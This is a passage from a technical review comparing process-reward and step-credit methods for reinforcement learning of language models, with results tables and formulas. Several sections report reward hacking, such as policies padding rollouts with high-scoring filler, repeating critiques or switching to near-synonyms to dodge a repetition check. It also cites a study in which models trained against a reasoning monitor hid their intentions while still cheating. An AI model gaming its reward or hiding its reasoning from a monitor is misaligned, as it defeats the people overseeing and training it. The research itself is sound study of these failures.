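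Checking answers on only a tenth of the problems has even less effect, because a reward of 1 for a correct answer then adds only 0.025 to the reward for a genuine attempt in this example, averaged over all problems. The numbers are invented, but the example suggests that a run like Cheng and colleagues' could remain stable simply because the policy had not yet found the exploit. The later hacking in the repeated runs is consistent with that. Some methods keep the two rewards from competing by first using the answer check to decide whether a rollout deserves credit.

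### Retraining the scorer

If the problem is that the policy has changed, the PRM can be updated on the policy's new rollouts. Cheng and colleagues recommend this as future work, and *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* does it in rounds. The first PRM learns from the original policy's rollouts, the policy trains against it, and the next PRM learns from the improved policy's rollouts. More of these rollouts are successful, which should make the second PRM a better guide. But each PRM stays fixed within its round, so the policy can still exploit it before the next one is trained.

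PRIME shortens that delay by updating its PRM with every batch, which is practical because an implicit PRM needs no step labels. A PRM that learns from step labels needs new ones for each update, from people, another model or sampled continuations.

Retraining the PRM more often doesn't guarantee success either. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), cites work by Wolf and colleagues in which refreshing a reward model reduced hacking only under particular choices of update and data. The survey also warns that a policy and its scorer can adapt to each other and end up with the same blind spots. For example, if the new labels come from a model with the same weakness as the old PRM, retraining will preserve that weakness.

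Retraining can also target known weaknesses. Tiwari and colleagues recommend training PRMs on altered solutions like those in their first experiment. *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (2026) cites Juneja and colleagues, who train a generator together with the PRM so that the generator keeps producing harder examples of faulty reasoning. This approach covers more than a fixed list of exploits, but it can still miss exploits that a policy would find and the generator does not.

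Fixing one exploit often leads to another. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) rewarded a model for writing critiques that resembled human ones. When the reward measured how many of the human points the model covered, the model wrote far too many critiques. The researchers switched to a measure that also penalised unnecessary points, but after long training the model began repeating identical critiques, and its process reward rose while its outcome reward fell. They then instructed the scorer to check for repetition first. That may work against exact copies, but the policy that switched to near-synonyms had already evaded a similar check.

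### Limiting the optimisation

Another approach is to keep the policy from moving far enough to find the mistakes. The KL penalty is the usual tool, and Gao and colleagues' runs included one with a weight $\beta$ of 0.1. A short calculation shows why it didn't stop the padding. If $R(y)$ is the total reward of a rollout, the objective is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[R(y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

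This equals a constant minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence between $\pi$ and the policy

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

so $\pi^*$ is the best possible policy under the penalty. A filler line with a score of 0.9 multiplies the exponential by $e^{0.9/0.1}=e^9$, or about 8,100. If the line doesn't affect the rest of the solution, the padded version is more likely under $\pi^*$ whenever the reference model would write that line there with a probability above 1 in 8,100. Once a solution contains a few copies of a short line, most language models will predict another copy with a much higher probability than that.

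A larger $\beta$ would discourage the filler, but it would also hold back useful changes. Wang and colleagues note that a KL penalty measures how far the policy has moved regardless of whether the change is an improvement, and that policies can overoptimise a reward even under strict KL limits.

Stopping early is simpler. If the process reward keeps rising while accuracy on checked problems falls, the trainer can return to an earlier checkpoint. Detecting the fall requires some problems with known answers, and stopping early limits how much the policy can learn. When hacking begins within 50 updates, there may be no useful earlier checkpoint.

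Zhao and colleagues phased out the process scores instead. They kept $\lambda$ at 0.5 for the first 20 updates, reduced it to zero over the next ten and then trained on outcomes alone. The average score rose to 0.447, compared with 0.334 with a fixed weight and 0.413 with outcomes alone, and only 6.2% of rollouts ran out of budget. However, they chose the timing after seeing when the fixed-weight run went wrong, so a different task would probably need its own trial run. Once $\lambda$ reaches zero, the process scores also no longer help assign credit.

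Combining several PRMs makes it harder to exploit the peculiarities of any one of them. Tiwari and colleagues suggest combining them because their two kinds of PRM failed in different ways, and Wang and colleagues cite experiments in which groups of outcome reward models substantially reduced hacking. But averaging can't remove mistakes that all the PRMs share. If they all score a step without access to later steps, they may all give a high score to a rollout that stops after its first line. A generative PRM that reads the finished rollout before scoring its steps could avoid this failure, and Cheng and colleagues regard generative PRMs as a promising direction. However, the scorer in the trailer experiment was also a general language model, so being able to reason about a step is not enough if the scorer doesn't have the rest of the rollout.

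Rewarding a policy for its visible reasoning may also make that reasoning a less faithful record of how the policy reached its answer. Wang and colleagues cite coding experiments by Baker and colleagues in which models trained against a monitor of their reasoning learned to hide their intentions while continuing to cheat.

### When the step reward is accurate

None of these failures shows that rewarding steps is harmful in itself. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) built a step reward for one 2025 AIME problem, which asks how many pairs of integers between −100 and 100 satisfy $12x^2-xy-6y^2=0$. They identified five parts of a valid solution, and a language model judged which parts each rollout had reached. Later parts earned exponentially more than earlier ones, which strongly rewarded the policy for continuing.

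Before training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct found the correct answer, 117, in 3.9% of 128 attempts. Training raised this to 10.2% with a final-answer reward and to 92.2% with the step reward. The policy had rarely completed the whole solution by chance, so the final-answer reward gave it little to learn from. The step reward gave credit for each part, so the policy could learn the solution in stages.

Partial credit could still rise without any correct answers. In another run, Clay and colleagues first trained the model to avoid the correct solution. Training with the step reward then raised the model's average reward to about 0.6, but the model never gave the right answer. The main result is also idealised, because training and testing used the same problem and the researchers knew its solution when they designed the reward. A PRM has to score steps in problems for which nobody has prepared a solution,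 and the researchers did not test whether their reward would remain accurate across many problems.

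## Does training with step scores beat training on final answers alone?

Adding step scores to GRPO has usually raised accuracy by a few percentage points on ordinary training problems, where nobody has written out the stages of a solution in advance. Few of the experiments can show that finer credit assignment caused the gain.

### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison uses the same starting model, the same problems and the same total compute, including the compute used to run the PRM, and changes only the reward. Each version also needs several training runs with different random seeds, because one run may do well by chance.

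The tests have to be large enough to detect a small gain. AIME has 30 problems a year, so one problem is worth 3.3 points, and a policy that solves 30% of them in a single attempt has a standard error of 8.4 points. Averaging many attempts per problem removes much of the randomness in the policy's answers, but the test still has only 30 problems. At around 60% accuracy, a test would need about 4,800 problems for a 2-point gain to equal two standard errors, if the two scores are independent. In practice somewhat fewer are enough, because both policies answer the same problems.

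Besides dividing credit among steps, a PRM brings in knowledge from its own training and gives GRPO a learning signal when the answers in a group are all right or all wrong. To isolate the effect of dividing credit, researchers should therefore also train a control policy on the same scores reduced to one number per rollout.

### From *DeepSeekMath* to R1

Shao and colleagues published the first comparison in the paper that introduced GRPO. They trained a 1.3-billion-parameter version of their model once with a reward for the whole answer and once with step scores, which they normalised and summed. Training with step scores gave higher accuracy on both benchmarks, though the paper shows this only in a plot.

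Both rewards in that comparison came from learned models, which make mistakes. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether step scores would also beat a rule that checks the final answer. The paper used such a rule in a simpler method, online rejection sampling, which trains the policy to imitate its own right answers with equal weight and ignores the wrong ones. GRPO with a learned outcome reward did better than this method, but that comparison didn't test step scores.

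A year later, DeepSeek-AI stopped using learned rewards to train R1 on reasoning tasks. Besides the reward hacking, ill-defined steps and resources needed for retraining mentioned earlier, *DeepSeek-R1* cites the difficulty of judging steps automatically. Shao and colleagues had retrained their reward model between two rounds of training, and most of the improvement came in the first round.

These reasons come from experience, and there is no published accuracy figure for a run that used a PRM. They still carry some weight because of the scale of the training. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 updates of 512 rollouts each, or about 5.3 million in total, while several of the collapses described earlier began within a few hundred updates. DeepSeek-AI did use learned reward models to make R1 more helpful and harmless in general conversation. But it added their preference rewards only for the last 400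 of the 1,700 updates in R1's final stage, because it had found that longer training on them could lead to reward hacking.

Other developers seem to have been similarly cautious. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Step-GRPO* that PRMs are used little in commercial reinforcement learning compared with GRPO-style methods. They blame reward hacking and the high cost of step labels.

### Step scores only when every answer is wrong

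Much recent work tries to keep the final-answer check as the main training signal and use step scores as a supplement. *LLM Reasoning with Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Steps* (2026), for example, calls miscalibrated scores a central challenge for PRMs and changes GRPO's advantage to control how step scores interact with answer correctness.

*VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) has the most cautious design, using a PRM only when every rollout in a group is wrong. Groups with both right and wrong answers get the usual GRPO update, and groups with only right answers get none. All-wrong groups are common. Before training, a Qwen policy with 1.5 billion parameters produced no right answer for 45.6% of MATH problems. After one pass of GRPO through the data, the figure was still 39.9%. On the harder *DAPO* training problems, it fell only from 82.9% to 78.2%.

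For an all-wrong group, the program adds up the PRM's scores from each step to the end of the rollout and then normalises the sums over the group:

$$c_{i,j}=\sum_{k\ge j}s_{i,k},\qquad A_{i,j}=\frac{c_{i,j}-\text{mean}(c)}{\text{std}(c)}$$

Here $s_{i,k}$ is the score of step $k$ in rollout $i$. Agrawal and colleagues prove that adding the same constant to every sum in the group, or multiplying every sum by the same positive number, leaves the advantages unchanged. They conclude that the policy can't benefit from behaviour that inflates all the sums equally.

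The theorem doesn't protect against a writing style that raises every step's score by 0.1, because that style adds 1.0 to the first sum of a ten-step rollout but only 0.1 to the last. The policy can also still gain reward by padding its rollouts with extra steps, as it can whenever a program sums positive scores. The gate limits the damage, since the policy can exploit the PRM only on problems where it never finds the answer.

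The gate clearly helped. These are the average scores of the 1.5-billion-parameter policy, in per cent, on six sets of mathematics problems:

| Training | Average of six tests | Average without AMC |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 24.8 | 26.7 |
| Dr. GRPO | 26.6 | 28.8 |
| Step scores without the gate | 21.7 | 24.6 |
| VeriGate | 27.8 | 27.8 |

VeriGate improved on plain GRPO by 3.0 points, but most of that gain came from AMC, where it solved about ten more problems. AMC is a competition set that appears to have 83 problems. Without AMC, Dr. GRPO, which uses no PRM, did better than VeriGate.

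With a policy of 7 billion parameters, the average rose from 42.0% to 43.6%. The paper reports gains of about 20% for the smaller policy and 12% for the larger one, but these are averages of relative improvements. With the larger policy, VeriGate solved three AIME problems and GRPO solved two. That one extra problem counts as a 50% improvement and accounts for about 70% of the 12% figure. The paper reports no repeated training runs.

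The gate also has an inherent weakness, because it relies on the PRM for the problems that the policy finds hardest, and PRMs are least reliable on hard problems. Agrawal and colleagues plotted the PRM's scores for right and wrong solutions. The PRM separated them reasonably well on MATH-500, less well on OlympiadBench and worst on the *DAPO* problems, where many right solutions got low scores.

They also trained the small policy only on the 2,969 MATH problems that had produced all-wrong groups. It then scored 20.0% on MATH-500 with GRPO, 35.0% with VeriGate, and 36.4% with one PRM score per rollout. Step scores are evidently better than almost no reward. However, the paper doesn't give the untrained policy's score, so VeriGate may have improved the policy or only kept it from getting worse.

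In a further test, a second PRM scored the reasoning in rollouts from two policies. The average was 0.14 for VeriGate and 0.03 for a policy trained on whole-rollout PRM scores. Only about 1.6% of answers were right in either case, so the higher-scoring reasoning had not yet produced more right answers.

### Step scores for every answer

Ding, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *PRPO*, use step scores in every group and shift them up or down according to the final answer. The advantage of a token in segment $k$ of a rollout is

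$$A_t=\frac{s_k-0.5}{0.289}+R-\text{mean}(\mathbf R)$$

where $s_k$ is the PRM's score for the segment and $R$ is the outcome reward, which is +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. The numbers 0.5 and 0.289 are the mean and standard deviation of scores spread evenly between 0 and 1. There is no summation over later segments, so padding doesn't raise the credit of earlier text.

We can apply this to the wrong rollout from the counting problem whose four lines scored 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.4. With two right answers in a group of eight, the mean outcome reward is −0.5, so every token of a wrong rollout has 0.5 subtracted. The four lines get advantages of +0.88, +0.88, −1.54 and −0.85. The two correct lines become more likely despite the wrong answer, which is the purpose of step scores. But a rollout that stopped after an opening line with a score of 0.9 would also get +0.88, so the answer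 check is only a partial safeguard.

On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 64.4% when trained with PRPO and 61.2% with GRPO. The 7-billion-parameter version scored 72.0% with PRPO and 69.8% with GRPO. These gains are 16 and 11 problems out of 500, each about one standard error or less if we treat the scores as independent. Ding and colleagues also stopped each run at a different point. For the smaller model, the GRPO result comes from the second pass through the data and the PRPO result from the eighth.

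They also gave the policies many attempts at each competition problem and counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. Scores on such small tests are noisy. GRPO's score on the 2025 AIME fell from 37.9% with 32 attempts to 27.6% with 64, a loss of three problems. More attempts can't lower a policy's true score on this measure, so the drop must be due to chance, and it is as large as most of the differences between methods in the same table.

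The PRM took a lot of compute to run. Each update took 46.8 seconds without it and 80.8 seconds with it. Training used eight H200 processors, and the PRM also ran on eight. The PRM's eight were probably a separate set, because several training runs could share the PRM. If so, each update used about 3.5 times as much processor time as plain GRPO. When three runs shared the PRM, the factor was about 2.4. The extra processor time could have been used for more rollouts in plain GRPO, which would also have reduced the noise in its credit, but the paper doesn't include that comparison.

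PRPO also depends heavily on where it divides a rollout into segments. Ding and colleagues cut each rollout at up to five points where the policy was most uncertain about its next token, often at words such as "however" or "wait". Accuracy on MATH-500 was only 29.8% with evenly spaced cuts and 2.4% with random cuts, both far below the 49.8% that the untrained model scored with four worked examples in its prompt. Poorly divided step scores did much more harm than giving every token the same credit. The researchers suggest that badly placed segments mix correct and incorrect reasoning. The PRM may also have scored fragments poorly because it learned from complete steps.

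The method of normalisation also affected accuracy. When the program used the mean and standard deviation of the current scores instead of the fixed numbers, accuracy reached 64.0% and then dropped to almost zero from the sixth pass onwards. Ding and colleagues suspect that once most steps are good, a necessary step that scores slightly below the others gets a very large penalty.

*Process Advantage Signal Shaping* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method to address several of these problems together. It normalises process, outcome and format rewards separately, groups neighbouring text with similar scores into chunks that share credit, and divides the summed credit by length. Dividing by length stops rollouts from earning more credit just for being long, or for being short when most scores are negative, though high-scoring filler can still raise the average. The researchers report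 higher single-attempt accuracy than GRPO in every setting they tried, including mathematics with a PRM and question answering with step signals from another language model.

For PRIME, which updates its implicit PRM with every batch, Li and colleagues list results next to those of SimpleRL-Zoo, which trained with rule-based rewards. Both started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B:

| Test | PRIME | SimpleRL-Zoo |
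|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 26.7 | 26.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| AMC 2023 | 57.8 | 62.5 |
| MATH-500 | 79.2 | 82.4 |
| Minerva Math | 38.6 | 39.7 |
| OlympiadBench | 42.1 | 43.3 |

The table shows that a policy trained on rule-based rewards alone can match or outperform one trained with PRIME, one of the best-known PRM methods. The two projects used different data and training recipes, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of PRIME's token rewards.

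### One extra score per answer

Some of the largest gains come from methods that don't assign credit to steps at all. One is the rule of Tan and colleagues that adds a single rating of the reasoning to each right answer. They trained on 20,000 mathematics problems, and these are the average scores on four sets of mathematics problems:

| Policy | Without ratings | With ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 29.2 | 31.3 |
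| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.0 | 40.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 42.4 | 47.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 48.5 | 52.7 |

The first three policies used GRPO and the last used *DAPO*'s method. The ratings improved 28 of 30 results across six benchmarks and five policies, including one from outside the Qwen family, and this consistency is stronger evidence than any single score.

The advantage over GRPO appeared late in training. For the 7-billion-parameter policy, GRPO's accuracy on the 674 problems of OlympiadBench peaked at 46.3% after 750 updates and fell to 43.0% by update 1,090. With the ratings, accuracy kept rising, to 51.3%. Meanwhile, the share of problems from which GRPO learned nothing, because all the answers were right or all were wrong, grew from about 40% to 69%. The ratings kept providing a signal because they can distinguish between answers even when all of them are right.

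Most of the improvement came from how the program combined the two rewards. Multiplying the outcome reward by the rating gave a peak of only 46.7%, barely better than the outcome reward alone. Under this method, a wrong answer earns zero reward however well its reasoning scores, which prevented the collapse that the researchers saw when they trained on ratings alone. Normalising the ratings separately produced the other 4.6 points of the improvement.

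The judge behind the ratings, a language model with 20 billion parameters, received a full reference solution to each problem, while GRPO's rule needed only the final answer. Part of the gain may therefore come from information that the GRPO runs lacked.

Li and colleagues' *Step-GRPO* also reduces step scores to one number per rollout, despite its name. It averages the PRM's scores, giving early steps more weight, and divides the result by $\ln(n+e)$, where $n$ is the number of steps and $e\approx2.718$. A solution whose steps all score 1 receives 0.76 if it has one step and 0.39 if it has ten. The method then combines this reward with rewards for correctness and format.

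After training with Step-GRPO, at an estimated cost of $38, a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 scored 36.7% on the 2024 AIME, up from 28.7%. That is a gain of roughly two problems. The best competing model of its size in the paper scored 32.5%, roughly one problem fewer, but most of the competitors also trained on different data. In a closer comparison, accuracy rose faster during training with Step-GRPO than with a rule-based reward that favours short correct answers.

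The clearest improvement was that answers to AIME problems shrank from an average of 11,815 tokens to 2,779. But the reward falls as the number of steps grows, so much of this reduction could come from a length penalty, which doesn't need a PRM.

### Agents with tools

Each turn or tool call is a natural step for an agent, but success is often harder to check. *DRACO* (Gandhi, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) studies training without any check of the outcome. The language model GPT-5.4 writes a list of criteria for each task and adds new ones after reading the policy's rollouts. It then marks each rollout as passing or failing each criterion and cites the responsible steps. The rollout's reward is the number of passes minus the number of failures, divided by their total, and GRPO turns these rewards into advantages in the usual way.

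The method then redistributes each rollout's advantage among its steps. If $p_j$ and $f_j$ are the numbers of passed and failed criteria that cite step $j$, the step's quality is $Q_j=p_j/(p_j+f_j)$. Its weight $w_j$ is $Q_j$ when the rollout's advantage $A$ is positive or zero, and $1-Q_j$ when $A$ is negative. Every token in the step gets

$$a_j=A\cdot\frac{N\,w_j}{n_j\sum_k w_k}$$

where $n_j$ is the number of tokens in the step and $N$ the number in all the steps. The total over all tokens stays at $A\cdot N$, exactly as in GRPO. Dividing by $n_j$ means that a step can't gain influence by being long.

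Suppose a rollout has three equally long steps and an advantage of −0.58, and the judge passes the first two steps and fails the third. The weights are 0, 0 and 1, so the advantages are 0, 0 and −1.74, and the whole penalty falls on the faulty step. Unlike PRPO, this rule can't make a good step in a failed rollout more likely, because a step's advantage can't have the opposite sign to the rollout's.

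Gandhi and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-27B on 90 tasks from AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps that an agent operates by writing code. On 168 new tasks, the policy trained with DRACO succeeded 85.3% of the time, compared with 80.0% for a policy trained on AppWorld's own pass-or-fail tests and 69.4% for the model before this training.

Training without outcome checks surprisingly beat training with them, but the two policies learned from different information. DRACO used feedback from a strong commercial model that could explain what had gone wrong, whereas the other policy learned only whether each attempt passed or failed. When Qwen judged its own rollouts instead, success fell to 81.1%, close to the result with outcome rewards. On an older 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, DRACO reached 62.9%, less than the 66.2% reported for SALT, which derives step credit from verified outcomes.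 Answer checks are therefore still valuable where they exist.

Feng and colleagues use the answer check itself to score tool calls, in agents that write code to crop or enlarge an image. Besides the credit for the change in correctness described earlier, their method decides which parts of a rollout receive the final-answer advantage:

| Answer before the call | Answer after the call | Text that receives the final-answer advantage |
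|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | The whole rollout |
| Right | Wrong | The call and everything after it |
| Right | Right | The reasoning before the call |
| Wrong | Wrong | The reasoning before the call |

In the second row, sound reasoning isn't penalised for a misleading crop, and in the third, the agent earns no final-answer credit for a tool call it didn't need. In the last row, the tool call isn't penalised, so that the agent keeps trying its tools on hard questions. This requires only two short trial answers per rollout and no PRM.

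The resulting 7-billion-parameter model averaged 68.1% on twelve visual benchmarks, against 63.7% for the next-best agent of similar size. But that agent came from another project, and its training differed in more than the credit rule. Feng and colleagues also cite an analysis that found such agents improve mostly because the underlying model gets better, and only partly because of the tools. A higher final score is therefore weak evidence that the credit went to the right tool calls.

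### How much does credit for individual steps add?

Three of the studies trained a policy on judged scores both with and without dividing them among steps. Their results make it possible to separate the benefit of the extra scores from the benefit of finer credit:

| Method and test | Policy | Outcome reward only | One judged score per rollout | Judged scores per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRPO, MATH-500 | 1.5B | 61.2 | 64.0 | 64.4 |
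| PRPO, MATH-500 | 7B | 69.8 | 71.0 | 72.0 |
| VeriGate, six mathematics tests | 1.5B | 24.8 | 26.7 | 27.8 |
| DRACO with fixed criteria, agent tests | 27B | 51.0 | 52.7 | 52.0 |
| DRACO with new criteria for each task, agent tests | 27B | 51.0 | 53.3 | 55.7 |

PRPO and VeriGate use the judged scores in addition to the answer check, while DRACO uses them instead of it. DRACO's figures are averages over five measures of success on AppWorld and a customer-service benchmark.

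Going from outcome rewards to one judged score per rollout added 1.2 to 2.8 points. Dividing the scores among steps then changed the result by −0.7 to +2.4 points. In four of the five rows, adding the judged score helped more than dividing it among steps. The two PRPO gains from dividing the scores amount to two and five problems out of 500.

DRACO with new criteria is the best case for step credit. Both DRACO rows used the same redistribution rule, but it helped only when the judge had written criteria for the task at hand. General criteria may not show enough about which turn caused a failure. Gandhi and colleagues averaged the results of several late checkpoints, which makes the result depend less on stopping at a lucky moment, though checkpoints from one run can all be lucky or unlucky together.

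The evidence on speed is mixed. Setlur and colleagues' progress rewards improved both speed and final accuracy, which is still the most favourable result for step scores in mathematics. With the 7-billion-parameter policy, PRPO reached its best result after four passes through the data and GRPO after nine, but with the smaller policy GRPO peaked much earlier. Tan and colleagues' ratings helped most at the end of training, when plain GRPO had stopped improving. In the film-trailer experiment, step scores helped early in training but did harm if they were kept.

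The gains also don't change consistently with model size. VeriGate's gain fell from 3.0 points at 1.5 billion parameters to 1.6 at 7 billion, and PRPO's fell from 3.2 to 2.2 over the same range. Tan and colleagues' gain rose from 2.1 points at 3 billion parameters to 4.9 at 14 billion. The largest models tested had 14 billion parameters in the mathematics experiments and 32 billion in the agent experiments. The training runs were also short. DRACO's main run used about 9,600 rollouts, compared with R1-Zero's 5.3 million, so these experiments can't show whether step scores would remain safe in training on that scale.

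Independent checks are rare. The results for VeriGate, PRPO and DRACO all come from the groups that developed them. The main exception is the min-form method of Cheng and colleagues, which Ding and colleagues reran for comparison. It beat GRPO on MATH-500 by 3.0 points with the smaller policy and 1.6 with the larger one, which supports the original finding of a modest gain. In the reruns reported in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, however, the same method was often unstable across random seeds.

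Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with answer checks alone, Cheng and colleagues reached 79.4% on MATH-500, while Ding and colleagues reached 69.8% with GRPO. Ding and colleagues penalised answers longer than 1,024 tokens, which may explain part of the gap. This gap of almost ten points is several times the gain that either paper reports from step scores on the same test, so some of the published gains could disappear against a better-tuned baseline.

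## Can finer credit be had without a learned process reward model?

*Math-Shepherd* sampled continuations to label training data for a PRM. Newer methods sample them during policy training instead, without a PRM. Others get a signal for each step from the policy's own probabilities or from a teacher model.

### Continuing from every step

Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, replaced PPO's critic with fresh samples. At the end of each step, the current policy writes $K$ continuations. All tokens in step $k$ then receive the step's estimated progress:

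$$\hat V_k=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}r_{k,j},\qquad A_k=\hat V_k-\hat V_{k-1}$$

Here $r_{k,j}$ is the reward of the $j$-th continuation from the end of step $k$. After the last step, the rollout's own reward replaces the estimate. The policy has no frozen scorer to exploit, but it can still exploit weaknesses in the answer check. A guess that often works also still counts as progress.

The method needs a lot of extra sampling. Suppose a group has eight rollouts of ten steps, and the policy samples nine continuations after each of the first nine steps, for a total of 8 × 9 × 9 = 648 continuations. Each continuation has five steps on average, so they add 3,240 steps to the original 80, about 40 times the original sampling.

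The measured slowdown was much smaller. With $K=9$, a training step on MATH took 380 seconds with VinePPO and 80 with PPO for a 1.1-billion-parameter model, and 583 and 312 seconds for a 7-billion-parameter model. The slowdown is limited because PPO also has to train its critic, and because inference software can generate many short continuations at once. VinePPO matched PPO's best accuracy in about a third of the time with the smaller model and two-thirds with the larger one. Its final accuracy was also higher than that of PPO and GRPO on both MATH and GSM8K.

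To see why PPO did worse, Kazemnejad and colleagues estimated the true value of each prefix from 256 continuations. For most of training, the critic did little better than chance at picking the best of five possible next steps. Its errors were also larger later in a solution, where the text resembled its training data less. *TPPO* (2026) tries to improve the critic instead, by adding up one output per token to get the log-odds of success, which needs no extra rollouts.

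Nine continuations still give only a rough estimate. The standard error of a value can reach 0.17, and that of a difference between two values 0.24. In one of the paper's examples, the policy had to write (4 + 3c)/7 + 2 as a single fraction. Two consecutive routine steps received −0.3 and +0.4. A single estimate that was too low would produce this pattern, because the program adds it in the first difference and subtracts it in the second.

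Generating more ordinary rollouts might be a better use of compute than sampling continuations. In the earlier example with moves A and B, GRPO needed about eleven visits to A before its benefit equalled one standard error. With nine continuations before and after the move, about two visits are enough, but generating 40 times as many rollouts would give 40 times as many visits. Continuations are more useful once a solution is certain to succeed or fail. They then all have the same outcome, so the remaining steps get zero credit, whereas GRPO still gives those steps full credit or blame. Kazemnejad and colleagues gave each method the same number of training rollouts and did not count the continuations, so their accuracy comparison doesn't show which use of compute is better.

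### Segments and trees

One way to cut the cost is to estimate fewer values. Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Segment Policy Optimization* (SPO), divide each rollout into segments that contain five uncertain tokens, meaning tokens to which the policy gave a probability below 0.9. They estimate values only at the segment boundaries, and give the resulting advantage only to the uncertain tokens. The second change turned out to matter a great deal. These are accuracies on GSM8K, in per cent, for the 1.1-billion-parameter model:

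| Method | Advantage for all tokens | Advantage for uncertain tokens only |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 45.7 | 53.6 |
| SPO | 55.0 | 56.7 |

SPO beat ordinary GRPO by 11 points. GRPO gained 7.9 of those points by ignoring confident tokens, which required no extra continuations. Guo and colleagues suggest that ignoring these tokens reduces overfitting as well as improving credit. When both methods ignored them, SPO's segment values added only 3.1 points.

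Guo and colleagues also propose computing Setlur and colleagues' progress rewards from the same continuations, which would remove the need for a trained verifier. They use a best-of-$K$ prover, with $K$ equal to the number of continuations, and calculate its chance of success from each estimated value. This can magnify noise, since with nine continuations, one success instead of none raises the prover's calculated chance of success from 0 to 0.65.

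For long rollouts, SPO uses a tree in which the policy writes six openings, continues each in six ways and finishes each of those in six ways. This gives 216 rollouts. If the three parts are equally long, the tree takes 40% of the text that 216 separate rollouts would, and the policy can train on all of it. The value of a segment is the average value of its children, and its advantage is

$$\hat A(n)=\hat V(n)-\text{mean}_{m\in\text{Sib}(n)}\hat V(m)$$

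where $\text{Sib}(n)$ is the set of segments that continue the same prefix. This is the averaging that ordinary GRPO gets from accidental shared beginnings, but here the program chooses where to branch.

On MATH-500, the results for a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 depended on how much it could write:

| Token limit in the test | Before training | GRPO | SPO with a tree |
|---|---|---|---|
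| 2,000 | 56.6 | 62.0 | 73.6 |
| 4,000 | 74.0 | 75.2 | 82.8 |
| 32,000 | 83.8 | 84.0 | 84.8 |

When responses had enough tokens to finish, SPO solved only four more of the 500 problems than GRPO, so it mostly trained the policy to use fewer tokens to reach answers it could already find. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of SPO's tree from the effect of ignoring tokens the policy predicted with high confidence, because the GRPO run applied its advantage to all tokens.

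Hou, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *TreeRL*, branch at the tokens where the policy is most uncertain. If $L(s)$ is the set of finished rollouts that contain step $s$, and $V(s)$ the share of them that are right, the step receives

$$R(s)=\frac{\big(V(s)-V(\text{root})\big)+\big(V(s)-V(\text{parent})\big)}{\sqrt{|L(s)|}}$$

The second difference measures the step's progress. The first compares the step with the whole group, so a useless remark after a good opening still gets credit. For example, if the group's success rate is 0.25 and the value is 0.5 both before and after the remark, the numerator is +0.25.

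TreeRL generated 30 rollouts per problem using about as many tokens as 16 separate rollouts would take. A Qwen model with 14 billion parameters averaged 44.5% accuracy over six benchmarks when trained this way, compared with 41.6% when trained on separate rollouts with outcome rewards. Two other models gained 2.1 and 1.3 points. But TreeRL trained on 480 rollouts per update instead of 256, so part of the gain may come from the extra training. Hou and colleagues call the signal inherently resistant to reward hacking. This is reasonable in that there is no learned scorer to exploit, but the model could still exploit loopholes in the answer check.

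*TreeRPO* (2025) also compares steps that share a prefix, but cuts rollouts at fixed token lengths. It tested only a 1.5-billion-parameter model and acknowledges that its tree sampling is slow. For agents, *Tree Search for LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) branches only between complete agent steps, which avoids cutting a tool call in half. *CATPO* (2026) objects that earlier tree methods give every tree equal weight in training, and filters and repairs the rollouts before the update.

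### Influence and uncertainty

Other methods keep the rollout's ordinary advantage and divide it unevenly among the tokens. In Outcome-grounded Advantage Reshaping (OAR), Li and colleagues hide one token at a time and measure how much the model's prediction of its own final answer changes:

$$I_t=D_{\text{KL}}\big(P\,\|\,P^{(-t)}\big),\qquad A_t=A\,w_t,\qquad \sum_t w_t=n$$

$P$ is the predicted distribution over the answer, $P^{(-t)}$ is the distribution predicted with token $t$ hidden, and $n$ is the number of tokens. The weight $w_t$ rises with $I_t$. A version that needs less compute adds slight noise to all the tokens' representations and estimates each token's influence from gradients in a single backward pass.

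Entropy weighting uses uncertainty instead. If $H_t$ is the entropy of the policy's next-token distribution, which is high when many tokens are plausible, the version that Li and colleagues tested gives

$$A_t=A+\min\big(\alpha H_t,\ |A|/\kappa\big)$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus and $\kappa$ limits it. The bonus is never negative, so an uncertain token gets extra credit in a right answer and a smaller penalty in a wrong one. But a policy can also be uncertain about a mere choice of words.

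Li and colleagues included random weights as a control. These are average scores, in per cent:

| Token weights | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Relative training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal (GRPO) | 51.3 | 57.3 | 47.8 | 1.0 |
| Random | 51.1 | 56.8 | 47.8 | – |
| Entropy | 52.5 | 57.9 | 48.9 | – |
| OAR, gradients | 53.2 | 59.2 | 49.2 | 1.4 |
| OAR, hidden tokens | 53.7 | 59.5 | 49.7 | 4.2 |

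Random weights didn't help, so uneven weighting alone doesn't explain the gains. The other three methods ranked in the same order for all three policies, so the pattern is less likely to be luck. However, OAR is sensitive to its settings. With a different threshold for which tokens to boost, accuracy on MATH-500 was 74.2%, below GRPO's 75.8%, and boosting without suppressing any tokens made training unstable.

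Influence is also different from correctness. In the counting rollout that ended in 83, hiding the correct counts of 50 or 33 would probably change the predicted answer a lot. OAR would then give these correct tokens some of the largest penalties in the rollout. Because OAR only rescales the advantage, it can't make a correct step in a failed rollout more likely.

### Shapley values

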